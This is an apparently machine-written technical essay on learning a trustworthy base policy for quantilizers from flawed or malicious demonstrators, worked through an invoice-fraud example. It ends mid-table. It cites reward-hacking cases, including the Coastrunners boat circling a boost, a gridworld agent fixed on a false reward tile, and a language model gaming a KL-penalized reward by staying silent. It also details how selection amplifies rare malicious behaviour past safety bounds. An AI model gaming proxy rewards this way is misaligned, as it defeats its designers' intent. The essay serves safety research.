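# Learning a Trustworthy Base Policy from Erroneous, Low-Skill or Malicious Demonstrators

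## What is a base policy, and what would make one trustworthy?

A base policy is a model of ordinary behavior that a cautious AI system uses as its reference point. In any situation, it assigns a probability to each available action. Engineers usually build one by recording people doing a task and training a model to predict what they did. The cautious system either chooses from the actions that are likely under the base policy or is penalized for straying from them. This approach is also common outside safety research. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, describe all the leading language models of the time as built with reinforcement learning (training by reward) under a penalty for drifting away from a purely predictive base policy.

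Researchers call the people in the recordings demonstrators, and each recorded episode a demonstration. Demonstrators make mistakes, lack skill, or occasionally mean harm, and a model that imitates them can pick up any of these faults. Researchers have tried to fix this by giving doubtful demonstrations less weight, throwing them out, using statistics that tolerate a hostile minority, and building systems that ask for help where demonstrators disagree. What a fix must achieve depends on the purpose of the base policy, which stems from a problem with scores.

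### The trouble with maximizing a score

Designers can rarely write down everything they want, so they use a measurable proxy score instead. Any harm the score doesn't measure is a hidden cost. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) collects examples of systems that score well without doing what their designers wanted. An agent trained to earn points in the boat-racing game Coastrunners went in a small circle, hitting the same boost repeatedly, and never finished the race. Simulated creatures that were supposed to walk grew large legs and fell over, which counted as speed. In an abstract that appears in *New paper*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor gives the example of a system whose only task is to win money on the stock market, without regard for whether it crashes the market.

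A learned score can match its designers' wishes on nearly every ordinary action and still be badly wrong about a few unusual ones. These errors do little harm until something optimizes for a high score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) frames the test of a learned score as whether it stays reliable in the regions that optimization will reach, which a good fit to existing data does not guarantee.

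*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a small numerical example in which the proxy reward overrates some rare, low-quality outputs. As optimization gets stronger, true reward rises from 0.3085 under the base policy to about 0.666, then falls to 0.398. A second proxy in the same example has a large error close to what the base policy already does, and true reward drops from the start. Even a method that strictly limits optimization strength ends with a true reward of about 0.042 and a proxy reward of 0.870. Staying near the base policy therefore protects much less against proxy errors near that policy than against errors far from it.

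### What a quantilizer does instead

At a 2016 AAAI workshop, Taylor proposed the quantilizer, which does not fully maximize the proxy score. It ranks the base policy's actions by that score, keeps the top fraction q, and picks at random from that fraction in proportion to the base policy's probabilities. At q = 1, it imitates the base policy. As q shrinks toward zero, it approaches a maximizer that can choose only among actions the base policy might take.

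Carey's version of the definition specifies what happens to the action at the edge of the cut. If D(a) is the base policy's probability of action a and Q(a) is the quantilizer's, then actions that score above the cut get Q(a) = D(a)/q, actions below it get zero, and the single action that straddles it gets the remaining probability. For example, suppose q is 0.1 and three actions, from best-scoring to worst, have base probabilities 0.05, 0.15 and 0.80. The top action gets 0.05/0.1 = 0.5, the middle one gets the remaining 0.5, and the bottom one gets zero.

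In that example nothing grew more than tenfold, and this holds generally:

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q, for every action a.

The inequality is immediate for actions above and below the cut. The straddling action and the actions above it together hold at least q of the base probability. Their probabilities divided by q therefore add up to at least 1, so the probability left over for the straddling action is at most D(a)/q. The quantilizer's amplification factor, 1/q, is the most by which the selection step can multiply any action's probability.

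The bound on harm takes one more line. Let c(a) ≥ 0 be the hidden cost of action a. Then

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ Σ (D(a)/q)c(a) = (1/q) Σ D(a)c(a).

The quantilizer's expected hidden cost is at most 1/q times the base policy's, so at most ten times at q = 0.1 and a hundred times at q = 0.01. This bound holds even if nobody knows which actions carry the cost. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of puzzles about agents that are part of the world they act in, describes the appeal as being able to trust a class of actions without trusting each action in it.

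Taylor also proved that no other strategy offers a better trade-off on these terms. If an adversary puts the entire hidden cost on the action a strategy amplifies most, that strategy's expected cost is its amplification factor times the base policy's expected cost. No strategy with the same factor as the quantilizer can get a higher proxy score.

The guarantee holds only if hidden effects are costs, or at least have a limit on how good they can be. Carey shows that if they can be arbitrarily good as well as arbitrarily bad, only exact imitation keeps any guarantee. A strategy that shifts probability from one action to another might be giving up a large hidden benefit for a large hidden harm, and the two could cancel under the base policy. MIRI acknowledges that repetition also weakens the guarantee. If an agent quantilizes separately at each of m steps, the probability of a particular sequence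 can grow by a factor of (1/q)^m, which is a thousandfold after three steps at q = 0.1. The bound is also a multiple of the base policy's hidden cost, however large that cost is.

Experiments support quantilizers over maximizers more strongly than over imitation. In a gridworld from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), one tile displayed a reward of 1 but was truly worth 0, while the goal tiles displayed their true reward of 0.9. A standard learning agent spent nearly all its time on the false tile. A quantilizing agent collected a similar displayed reward and a much higher true one, though with more variance. Carey tried three games with misleading explicit rewards, and quantilizers beat reward maximizers in all three. Compared with plain imitation, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 did substantially better in one game, but quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other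 two. Carey points out that a real quantilizer has only samples from the base policy and only approximates the ideal selection, so the theorem does not strictly apply to it.

Engineers more often use a cruder relative, best-of-N, which draws N candidates from the base policy and keeps the one with the highest score. Its amplification factor is at most N, because an action can be selected only if it is among the N draws. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) traces the weakness of best-of-N to scores that match the true goal only on typical samples. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tried a softer rule on models that control robots, spreading the choice over several high-scoring candidates out of 75. The unsteered policy completed 43.8% of tasks safely, and the better settings raised this by about 8 to 9 percentage points. Very soft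 selection lost most of the gain. At present, gentler selection seems to help, but not by much.

### How imitation produces a base policy

The usual way to learn a base policy is behavioral cloning, which treats imitation as a prediction problem. From the recorded pairs of state s and action a, training looks for the policy π that minimizes

Σ log(1/π(a | s)),

where the sum runs over every pair in the recordings. A policy pays heavily for giving low probability to something a demonstrator did. Minimizing this sum is the same as maximizing the probability of the whole set of recordings, which statisticians call maximum likelihood estimation. In the simplest case, one state that comes up again and again, the answer is just the observed frequency. If demonstrators chose an action 30 times in 100, the best-fitting policy chooses it with probability 0.3.

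The mathematics of behavior cloning does not require an optimal demonstrator, although the textbook *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) presents cloning with that assumption. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) allow the demonstrator's policy to be arbitrary. They prove that the clone's behavior converges on the demonstrator's at a rate of roughly one over the number of episodes, provided the family of policies under consideration includes the demonstrator's. They also note that the cloning objective is the basis of language modeling. The demonstrator's optimality still matters because it makes the clone worth having, since cloning converges on whatever the demonstrator did.

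That convergence applies to situations like the recorded ones. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, reports that every variant of cloning is limited because training covers the demonstrated states but not the unfamiliar ones a policy reaches through its own errors.

### Two ways to measure distance between policies

Total variation distance is the largest difference in the probability that two policies give to the same event. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of P from Q, written KL(P‖Q), is the average of log(P(a)/Q(a)) over actions a drawn from P. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural.

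A clerk handling a payment can either pay the supplier or divert the money. A trusted clerk never diverts it, but a learned base policy does so with probability 0.01. The total variation distance between them is 0.01 and KL(clerk‖base) is also about 0.01, so the imitation looks excellent on both measures. However, KL(base‖clerk) is infinite, because the base policy sometimes diverts money and the clerk never does.

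The direction matters because cloning reduces KL(clerk‖base), while a KL penalty on the system limits KL(system‖base). Cohen and colleagues point out that the two together put no limit on KL(system‖clerk). In the example, a small KL budget is enough to exploit this gap, since a system that always diverts the money has a KL divergence of only ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, from the base policy. Cohen and colleagues tuned a language model to play a teacher, with a reward for cheerful replies from the student and a budget of 20 nats for the whole conversation. The model learned to say nothing, since an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward.

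Limiting total variation is still worse than limiting KL divergence. With a total variation budget of 0.05, a system could divert 5% of payments even if its base policy were the trusted clerk, and Cohen and colleagues prove that under such a budget only the highest-scoring actions gain probability. A finite KL budget around the clerk would rule out diversion entirely. The quantilizer's cap is stricter than a KL budget. It implies a KL divergence of at most ln(1/q), about 2.3 nats at q = 0.1, and it limits each action separately, while a KL budget limits only an average.

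### Three kinds of bad demonstrator

Demonstrators make different kinds of mistakes. Some know the job but make occasional random errors, such as mistyping an amount. *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (2025) models each of their recorded actions as the intended action plus noise, so the mistakes scatter around the right answer. Others lack skill and repeat the same mistakes. A clerk who never learned to look for duplicate bills pays duplicates every time, and more recordings of that clerk only make the habit easier for a policy to learn.

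A malicious demonstrator who knows what the proxy score measures can deliberately choose a harmful action that scores well. *Embedded Agency* calls this adversarial Goodhart, where an intelligent agent manipulates the proxy to make it worse. The name comes from Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being useful once people optimize for it. Selecting demonstrations by score tends to exclude random slips, which have no particular reason to score high, and unskilled actions, which usually score low, but it may well favor malicious ones.

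Suppose a company has recorded 10,000 episodes of people settling invoices. In 9,000, a competent person checks each bill against the order and the delivery before paying. Another 900 show low-skill work that is slow and misses duplicate bills. In the last 100, someone commits fraud by approving invented bills from a supplier they secretly control. The proxy score is invoices closed per hour, and the fraudulent episodes score highest because invented bills don't need checking. The contamination rate ε, the share of demonstrations that are bad, is 10%, and malicious demonstrations make up 1% of the total. (Competent people also make occasional mistakes that don't make the whole episode bad.) If an "action" means a whole episode, the quantilizer's cap applies once per episode, and a quantilizer that ranks by speed will draw on the fraudulent episodes first.

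### What "trustworthy" means

Cohen and colleagues ask only for a policy that avoids the particular bad outcomes at issue, not one that people can trust in every sense. Trust in a base policy is likewise relative to some harm, here fraud or careless payment, and it requires three things.

Bad actions have to be rare under the base policy, and the more damage an action does, the rarer it has to be. Fraud in one episode out of a hundred may well do more harm than missed duplicates in nine. Carey formalizes this idea as a "k-adequate" demonstration, whose average hidden loss is at most k.

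Harmful actions also have to stay rare after selection, which can raise a loss of k to k/q. At q = 0.1, a designer who will tolerate a harmful action once in a thousand tries needs a base policy that produces it no more than once in ten thousand.

Finally, nobody can have selected among the demonstrations without the designer's knowledge. The quantilizer's bound is relative to whatever base policy it receives. If someone has already kept only the fastest tenth of the recordings, a 0.1-quantilizer can make an action 100 times likelier than it was among the original demonstrators, but a designer who looks only at the last step will calculate a factor of ten. Such a cut could easily pass for data cleaning, and in the invoice records it would keep all 100 fraudulent episodes.

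## What does plain imitation learn from people who err, lack skill or mean harm?

Behavioral cloning copies a group of people in proportion to how often each of them acts. Suppose person i supplied a share w_i(s) of the recordings made in state s, and takes action a there with probability π_i(a | s). Given enough recordings and a flexible enough model, the policy with the lowest cloning loss is

π(a | s) = Σ w_i(s) π_i(a | s),

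which is the weighted average of everyone in the data. The loss has no term for skill or honesty, so a fraudulent approval counts as much as a careful one. Methods that correct the mixture, for instance by trusting some demonstrations less, work by changing the weights.

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves that an average like this can never beat its best member when every expert handles the same inputs equally often. Expected reward is linear in the action probabilities, so the average policy earns the average of the experts' rewards, and at least one expert does as well or better. If people handle different inputs, each person's weight in the average varies by input, which can help or hurt. When each person mostly does the work they are best at, the weights favor the right person for each input, and the clone may beat them all.

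The weights can also favor the wrong person. Suppose that in the invoice records, a bill with no matching order appears in all 100 fraudulent episodes, where the clerk approves it, and in only 50 honest ones, where the clerk rejects it. The clone then approves such bills with probability 100/150, or about 67%. Even if fraud makes up only 1% of the whole dataset, it can make up any share of the data in the few states where it happens.

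The formula gives no answer for states that nobody visited, so the model has to extrapolate. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu and colleagues, 2022) examined neural network policies trained by maximum likelihood to control a simulated robot hand. Near the recorded episodes, the spread of predicted actions reflected the spread in the demonstrations. Away from them, the predicted spread collapsed to nearly zero, so the policy looked most certain where it had no data.

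### When mistakes cancel

Early cloning researchers noticed that their programs sometimes outperformed the people they copied. In *Problem Decomposition and the Learning of Skills*, the AI researcher Donald Michie quotes his and R. A. Chambers's 1969 account of a program that balanced a pole on a moving cart. The person it copied was inconsistent even within one situation, and a single wrong push could drop the pole. The program sorted situations into boxes, tallied what the person had done in each, and from then on always made the choice the tally favored. Chambers and Michie described the person's errors as "averaged out". Researchers came to call this the clean-up effect.

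*Learning to Fly* (Sammut, Hurst and colleagues, 1992) trained an autopilot to imitate people in a flight simulator. Three people each flew a fixed plan from takeoff to landing 30 times, producing about 90,000 recorded events in total. A learning program turned each pilot's log into decision trees (nested if-then rules) for the controls, then pruned the branches that added little accuracy. Sammut (1996), in *Automatic construction of reactive control systems using symbolic machine learning*, explains that the logs were full of spurious actions, caused by inconsistency and by corrections after a lapse of attention. Pruning seems to have removed their effects, and the resulting autopilot flew very smoothly. Policies learned from people operating a simulated container crane also outperformed the people they imitated.

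In both the pole and the flight experiments, the improvement came from replacing a range of recorded actions with the most common one, which goes beyond averaging. Keeping only the favored choice and pruning a tree both do this. A clone that sampled from the whole range would have made mistakes as often as the demonstrators did.

Zhang and colleagues tested the same idea on chess. They trained transformers, the kind of neural network behind most language models, to predict the next character in transcripts of online games. They trained each model only on games between players rated up to a certain level. At a sampling temperature of 1, a model picks moves with the probabilities it learned. Lower temperatures shift probability toward the likeliest moves, and near zero the model always plays the likeliest one, which amounts to a majority vote among the players it learned from. At a temperature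 of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players.

Most of the gain came from a few positions. For the model with the 1000 cap, the lower temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, and by more than 5 points in some positions. This fits Zhang and colleagues' explanation that a weak player plays reasonably well until a blunder at a key moment. If different players blunder in different ways, each blunder gets a small share of the model's probability, and lowering the temperature makes it less likely to be played.

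A majority vote can provably beat the best expert when a single expert knows the right answer but sometimes picks at random, or when several experts are each good at different things. Suppose two clerks assign bills to one of ten accounts. Each knows a different half of the suppliers perfectly and guesses on the rest, so each is right 55% of the time. A clone that samples from their average is also right 55% of the time, but one that picks the most likely account is always right, because the correct account has probability 0.55 and each wrong one has 0.05.

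Zhang and colleagues suggest that the 1500 model failed to improve because its data lacked this diversity. They reason that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but that a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated player who does the same. In common positions, the recorded moves did vary less as the rating cap rose. The explanation also agrees with the theory, but three models are weak evidence for it.

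Michie reports that the clean-up effect appeared in all four tasks that researchers had studied, but that the best clones in every task came from a single person's examples. People can do the same task well in different ways, and a blend of their methods may work badly. *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning* (Bain and Sammut, 2001) describes how one pilot can hold altitude with the throttle and another with the elevators, which is why each pilot got a separate autopilot. *Qualitative Reconstruction of Control Skill* (Bratko, 1997) describes the effect as only occasional and says the methods could not guarantee a good clone from any given set of recordings.

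Cleaning up a demonstrator's errors can also remove useful behavior. In a version of the pole-balancing task that Michie describes, the score depended mainly on how often the cart crossed the middle of the track. A clone balanced the pole more accurately than the expert but scored poorly, because the expert's errors and corrections had moved the cart across the middle. Flight logs can also contain few examples of recovery, because a pilot in calm air rarely has to recover from anything. Sammut cites later work in which random disturbances during the demonstrations produced much more robust autopilots.

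### Errors that people share, and intent

A clone that always takes the most likely action amplifies common mistakes. If six in ten clerks pay duplicate bills, that clone pays all of them, while a clone that samples from the clerks' behavior pays 60%. Unskilled people often make the same mistakes, because beginners usually find the same things hard.

Malicious decisions don't cancel out either, because a fraudster approves the invented bill every time. Sharpening the clone removes the fraud in states where honest people outnumber the fraudster by 99 to 1. But for the unmatched bills, where two out of three recorded decisions are fraudulent, sharpening raises the approval rate from 67% to 100%.

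A base policy that always takes its most likely action also gives a quantilizer built on it only one action to choose from. The quantilizer is useful because the base policy occasionally does something unusual and good, but a base policy that keeps those actions at their natural rate will keep the unusual bad ones too.

### One action at a time, or one person at a time

How a clone misbehaves over a long task depends on whether it uses the history of the episode to predict actions. Suppose a task has 100 steps and 1% of the demonstrations come from malicious people, who act maliciously at every step, while honest people never do. Suppose also that the current state gives no hint of who is acting, and that a clone that uses the history and a clone that uses only the current state both fit the data perfectly.

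A history-blind clone predicts each action from the current state alone, and at every step it acts maliciously with probability 0.01, whatever it did before. An episode's probability is a product with one policy term for each step (Yang, Nachum and colleagues, 2023, *Foundation Models for Decision Making*), so the chance that a 100-step episode contains no malicious action is 0.99^100, or about 37%. A history-aware clone predicts each action from the whole episode so far. After one malicious step, only the malicious demonstrators in the data match that history, so the clone continues to act as they did.

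| | History-blind clone | History-aware clone |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of malicious steps per episode | 1 | 1 |
| Episodes with at least one malicious step | 63% | 1% |
| Episodes where three particular steps are all malicious | 0.0001% | 1% |

A designer who measured only the average rate of malicious steps would see no difference between the history-blind clone and the history-aware one. The history-blind clone is far more dangerous when a single bad step does the damage, such as deleting the only backup, while the history-aware clone is far more dangerous when the harm takes several coordinated steps.

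The history-blind clone blends people at every step, so it behaves like nobody in the data. It also falls outside the convergence guarantee of Foster and colleagues, which requires the family of policies to include the demonstrator's own. The family does not include it here because the same person acts throughout an episode, so the policy of a crowd treated as one demonstrator depends on history, and no history-blind policy can reproduce that.

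The one-in-a-million figure (0.01^3) depends heavily on the assumptions. If any three malicious steps add up to a fraud, whenever they occur, then about 8% of the history-blind clone's episodes contain one. The state may also record earlier steps. For example, a fraud might consist of registering a fake supplier, entering a bill and approving it. Only fraudsters' recordings contain states with the fake supplier in the system, so once the clone reaches such a state, it will copy their next two steps. The chance of the whole fraud is then close to 1%, even though the clone has no memory. One in a million is therefore the favorable extreme, and the figure for real office work is probably closer to 1%, because such work leaves records at every step.

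Relaxing the assumptions makes the history-aware clone less predictable too. Suppose honest people accidentally take a malicious-looking step one time in a thousand, and an episode opens with such a step. The odds that the person is malicious are then 0.01 to 0.99 × 0.001, or about 10 to 1, so a perfect clone continues as a malicious person about 91% of the time. The same arithmetic applies when the clone produced the first step by chance. A patient fraudster, who works honestly for 97 steps and steals in the last three, is worse for anyone monitoring the system, because the history before the theft matches an honest episode exactly and the clone's early behavior gives no warning.

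In Bratko's pole-balancing experiment, a clone trained without history did not reproduce the person's style. A student who had learned the task used a machine learning program to clone his own control of the cart, treating each moment as a separate example. The clone succeeded at the task but switched the direction of the push about five times as often as the student did. Bratko then added the previous push to the inputs and described the state only in rough, qualitative terms. The resulting rules mostly kept the push in the same direction until the pole neared upright, as the student had done.

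### Robots with teachers of mixed skill

The standard test of this problem for robots comes from *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021). Six people remotely controlled simulated robot arms. Two were experienced, two adequate and two inexperienced, and each gave 50 demonstrations per task. For comparison, one experienced operator gave 200. In the Square task, the arm has to pick up a square nut and fit it onto a rod. A clone without memory succeeded 78.7% of the time when it learned from the single operator and 52.7% when it learned from the six. For a clone with memory, the rates were 84.0% and 78.0%.

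On Square, memory added about 5 points with one teacher and 25 with six, as we would expect if memory lets a model stick to one person's way of working. But on a harder two-arm task, memory added 54 points with either dataset, which means much of its benefit must come from something else.

Adding poor demonstrations sometimes helped. When Mandlekar and colleagues added the 100 inexperienced demonstrations to the 100 experienced ones, the memoryless clone's success on Square fell from 58.7% to 46.7%, but the clone with memory improved from 66.0% to 73.3%. The same number of demonstrations from the single experienced operator gave 84.0%, so the mixture was still worse.

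In later work on the same data, the clone's skill did not simply follow the demonstrator's. *CUPID* (2025), which selects demonstrations by their estimated effect on the finished policy, found that the demonstrations people judge to be better do not necessarily produce the best policy. In *CuraEval*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a newer kind of model on subsets of the Square data chosen by many selection rules. No subset significantly beat training on all 300 demonstrations, which gave 79.7%.

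The comparisons among subsets of 75 demonstrations are more revealing. A subset of the shortest demonstrations, 60 from higher-skill operators and three from lower-skill ones, gave 63.0%, and a random subset gave 62.5%. A subset with 51 lower-skill demonstrations and two higher-skill ones gave 41.7%, so low skill did matter at that extreme. But skill does not explain all of the differences, because two subsets with the same number of demonstrations from each skill level gave 47.0% and 58.0%.

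Other researchers report larger gains from removing bad demonstrations. In *Quality over Quantity* (2026), training on only the top-scoring half of the demonstrations raised success to 93.3%, well above training on all of them. Its data included failed attempts, whereas Xu and colleagues used only successful ones, which may explain much of the disagreement. Results also depend on the evaluation method. One of Xu and colleagues' selection rules scored 10 points higher than using all the data in their first evaluation procedure, but 1 point lower in a revised one with the same training seeds.

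Poor demonstrations may do more damage to a model that starts out good. *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (2026) reports that even a small share of them can disproportionately harm an already trained policy during fine-tuning.

None of these demonstrators meant harm. The closest thing to sabotage is a small diagnostic dataset from Mandlekar and colleagues, in which one operator started from each of 100 positions twice, once placing a can in a bin and once deliberately throwing it outside. A faithful clone would succeed about half the time. The clones succeeded 64.0% of the time without memory and 70.0% with it, but they may still have copied the sabotage at close to its full rate. The researchers reported each training run's best result from 40 checkpoints, with 50 attempts at each, and a clone that threw the can away exactly half the time would score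 about 65% on that measure by luck.

### Whether a model continues in kind

A model with memory can lower its training loss by distinguishing between people, since knowing who is acting makes the next action easier to predict. The evidence on how far real models do this is indirect. Zhang and colleagues found that their chess model's internal representations reflected the identities of the two players, even though the model received no ratings. This suggests that a model can pick up who is playing from the moves alone. It does not establish that the model plays worse after a weak opening, or that a model would also infer intent, which a careful person hides.

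A direct test would give a clone the opening of a malicious episode and compare the probability of a malicious next step with the clone's overall rate of malicious steps. If the probability is much higher, the clone is continuing the kind of behavior it was shown, and one accidental slip could set off a long run of bad behavior. An opening from a skilled, honest episode should then have the opposite effect, which would give designers an easy way to steer the model. If a model with memory hasn't been tested this way, it is safer to assume that it can imitate a person who supplied 1% of the demonstrations, including their intentions, in 1% of episodes.

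## How much does a quantilizer magnify a rare malicious demonstration?

If invoice clerks commit fraud in 1% of episodes, a faithful clone of them will too. A quantilizer built on that clone keeps only the fastest fraction q of episodes, and the fraudulent episodes are the fastest. The quantilizer can multiply the fraud rate by at most 1/q, and whether it reaches that limit depends on how the fraudulent episodes score.

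### The limit, and when selection reaches it

Let B be the set of bad actions, and let ε be their total probability under the base policy. The quantilizer multiplies no action's probability by more than 1/q, so adding up over the bad actions gives

Q(B) = Σ Q(a) ≤ Σ D(a)/q = ε/q.

A probability also can't exceed 1, so the bad share of the output is at most min(1, ε/q).

The actual bad share depends on what fraction h of the bad probability scores in the top q. The top slice has total probability q, of which hε is bad, so the output is bad with probability hε/q, ignoring the one action that may fall only partly inside the slice. Selection therefore multiplies the bad share by h/q.

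If every bad action is in the top q fraction, h is 1 and the share reaches ε/q. This happens with the invoice records. At q = 0.1 the quantilizer picks among the fastest 1,000 of the 10,000 episodes, which include all 100 fraudulent ones, so fraud rises from 1% to 10%. At q = 0.01 it picks among the fastest 100, all of which are fraudulent.

If the fraudster worked at the same pace as everyone else, about a tenth of the fraudulent episodes would be in the fastest tenth. Then h equals q, and fraud stays at 1% however small q gets. If the score penalized bills with no matching order, the fraudulent episodes would fall below the cutoff and fraud would drop to zero. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* points out that a score that overrates every action by the same amount also does no harm, because the ranking doesn't change.

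Selecting for speed does remove the 900 low-skill episodes, because they are slow. At q = 0.1, 10% of the output is still bad, as in the recordings, but all of the bad episodes are now fraud. A designer who tracked only the total share of bad episodes would miss this change.

To test how often real scores favor bad outputs, *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) sorted candidate outputs into ten groups by score and measured how often each group was misaligned, using three selection methods and two kinds of deliberately misaligned model. A misalignment rate that rises with the score predicts amplification, and most of the curves were flat to within 10 percentage points. Apparently, scores often fail to separate good outputs from bad ones, in which case selecting by score is harmless. But this measurement is too coarse to detect the amplification of rare malice. Plotted the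 same way, the invoice records would show fraud in 10% of the fastest group and none in the other nine. That curve is nearly as flat as the paper's curves, yet it represents the full tenfold amplification.

### Best-of-N and KL budgets

Best-of-N, a cruder relative of quantilizing, has a similar limit. If fraud always scores highest, best-of-N returns a fraudulent episode whenever at least one of its N draws is fraudulent, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − ε)^N. For ε = 1%, this is 9.6% at N = 10 and 63% at N = 100, compared with 10% and 100% for a quantilizer with amplification factor N. Best-of-N returns fraud less often because a batch sometimes contains several fraudulent episodes and it can return only one.

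If 1% of outputs are fraudulent and the score is unrelated to fraud, 63% of batches of 100 contain a fraudulent output, but best-of-N returns one only 1% of the time. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, distinguish the chance that a batch contains an unsafe output from the chance that it is returned. They study a common method that draws N outputs, discards those that a learned safety model rejects, and returns the remaining one with the highest learned reward. In their experiments, the risk grew at large N mainly because an unsafe output that passed the filter became more likely to outscore every safe one. They calculate that if 1% of all outputs are unsafe, pass the filter and outscore every safe output, the chance of returning an unsafe one is at least about 63% at N = 100 and 99% at N = 500.

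Their theory also relaxes the assumption that every bad action outscores every good one. Only the very top of the score range matters. If unsafe outputs have the heavier upper tail, meaning they are increasingly overrepresented at more extreme scores, the chance of returning one approaches 1 as the number of draws N grows, even when the filter rarely errs and both learned scores have tiny average errors. In the worst case, (1/ε) ln(1/δ) draws are enough to return an unsafe output with probability 1 − δ, where ε is the share of unsafe outputs. For a 95% probability, that is about 300 draws when ε is 1% and about 30,000 when ε is 0.01%. Making the unsafe share a hundred times smaller therefore allows a hundred times more draws at the same risk, and a designer with enough compute may well use them.

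The other practical relative, a KL budget, gives much weaker protection. A policy that commits fraud with probability p, on top of a base rate of 1%, can have a KL divergence from the base policy as low as

p ln(p/0.01) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/0.99).

By this formula, a budget of 0.1 nats allows fraud in 8% of episodes, and 1 nat allows it in 36%. A budget of ln(1/ε), about 4.6 nats, allows fraud in every episode.

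In practice, designers usually subtract a penalty, β times the KL divergence, from the reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) notes that they often adjust β during training to keep the divergence near a target. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) explains that the best policy under such a penalty multiplies each action's base probability by an exponential function of its score and then rescales. In the invoice case, the odds of fraud start at 1 to 99 and become even when fraud scores about 4.6β higher than honest work. The penalty puts no fixed cap on the multiplier. The main result of *Catastrophic Goodhart* is that a KL penalty does not mitigate heavy-tailed errors in the reward, whose extreme values are not vanishingly rare.

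The same KL budget allows larger changes in behavior when the clone has memory. If only malicious people ever take a certain first step, that step uses 4.6 nats, and afterward the clone continues the fraud unprompted with no further divergence. Averaged over a 100-step episode, that is only 0.046 nats per step. Cohen and colleagues saw the same pattern in their teacher experiment, where the model used most of its budget in the first few replies to switch into silence and then needed almost none to stay silent. When the conversation was longer but the total budget was the same, silence was about as frequent or more frequent. They advise designers to watch the total divergence over an episode instead of the divergence per step.

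### Why the cost theorem still holds

A quantilizer can commit fraud in every episode without violating the theorem that limits its hidden cost to 1/q times that of the base policy. Suppose a fraudulent episode costs the company $50,000 and no other episode has a hidden cost. The base policy then loses $500 per episode on average. The quantilizer loses $5,000 at q = 0.1 and $50,000 at q = 0.01, where every episode is fraudulent. These losses are exactly 10 and 100 times $500, the most the theorem allows.

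The problem is the theorem's premise that the demonstrations are k-adequate, Carey's term for having an average hidden loss of at most k. This is meant to let a teacher leave things out of the objective as long as the demonstrations show them properly, but a fraudster leaves honesty out of both the objective and the demonstrations. The theorem still applies, but with k = $500 its guarantee is very weak.

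A quantilizer amplifies only actions near the top of the proxy ranking, so a demonstrator who knows the proxy score can choose harmful actions that rank there. Such a demonstrator can act like the adversary in Taylor's optimality proof, who puts all the hidden cost on the most amplified action. A malicious demonstrator can therefore achieve the worst case, which careless ones almost never would.

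The guarantee has a second condition, that no action can have a hidden benefit greater than some limit c. Write I(a) for the hidden reward of action a, positive or negative. Then c − I(a) is never negative, so the theorem applies to it as if it were a cost, and rearranging gives

expected hidden reward ≥ −k/q − (1 − q)c/q.

The second term can be far larger than the first. Suppose each of the 9,900 episodes without fraud also brings a $500 benefit that the speed score doesn't record, perhaps because clerks notice suppliers' mistakes. The clone's average hidden loss is now $5 per episode, since the benefits almost cancel the losses from fraud. At q = 0.1, the quantilizer loses an average of $5,000 per episode from fraud and gains $450 from the rest, a net loss of $4,550. This is 910 times the clone's loss, and again exactly the maximum the formula allows.

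So a low average hidden loss in the recordings is weak evidence of safety when good and bad surprises can offset each other. MIRI reports a related weakness in Taylor's paper, that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. Carey proves that when hidden losses are limited but hidden benefits are not, either plain imitation or outright maximization has a better guarantee than anything in between.

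### Which distance a quantilizer needs

Using only honest demonstrators does not fully solve the problem, because a clone only approximates them. Suppose a clone is within total variation distance δ of a policy that never commits fraud. The clone may still commit fraud with probability up to δ, and a quantilizer can raise that to δ/q. If δ = 0.01, the clone commits fraud at most 1% of the time, but a quantilizer that uses it as a base policy with q = 0.01 may commit fraud every time.

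To keep fraud at a given level, δ has to shrink in proportion to q. If the clone's error shrinks roughly as one over the number of recorded episodes, the rate Foster and colleagues proved, then a q ten times smaller requires about ten times as many episodes for the same protection.

A cloned policy can also give bad behavior a higher probability than its share of the recordings. Cohen and colleagues observe that a budget of 10 nats is enough for a behavior with a base probability of about 1 in 22,000. Under that budget, their model became a teacher who often answered with silence, and they doubt that even 1 in 22,000 of the training conversations contained such a teacher. They suggest that imitators give extra probability to simple behaviors that no demonstrator showed. Selection therefore depends on the learned policy's ε, which counting bad recordings may underestimate.

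A limit on ratios would fix this. Suppose the clone gives no action more than R times the probability that the trusted demonstrators give it. The quantilizer multiplies the clone's probabilities by at most 1/q, so it gives no action more than R/q times the demonstrators' probability. Actions the demonstrators never take keep probability zero. The logarithm of the largest ratio between two policies' probabilities is the Rényi divergence of order infinity, and the KL divergence is the Rényi divergence of order 1.

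The table below compares this distance with three looser ones. Each row covers policies that are no farther from the base policy than a 0.1-quantilizer is, as measured by that row's distance. The last column gives the highest fraud rate such a policy could have if the base policy's rate is 1%. The chi-squared divergence is the average of (Q(a)/D(a) − 1)² over actions drawn from the base policy.

| Distance from the base policy | Value for a 0.1-quantilizer | Most fraud allowed |
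|---|---|---|
| Largest ratio | 10 | 10% |
| Chi-squared divergence | 9 | 31% |
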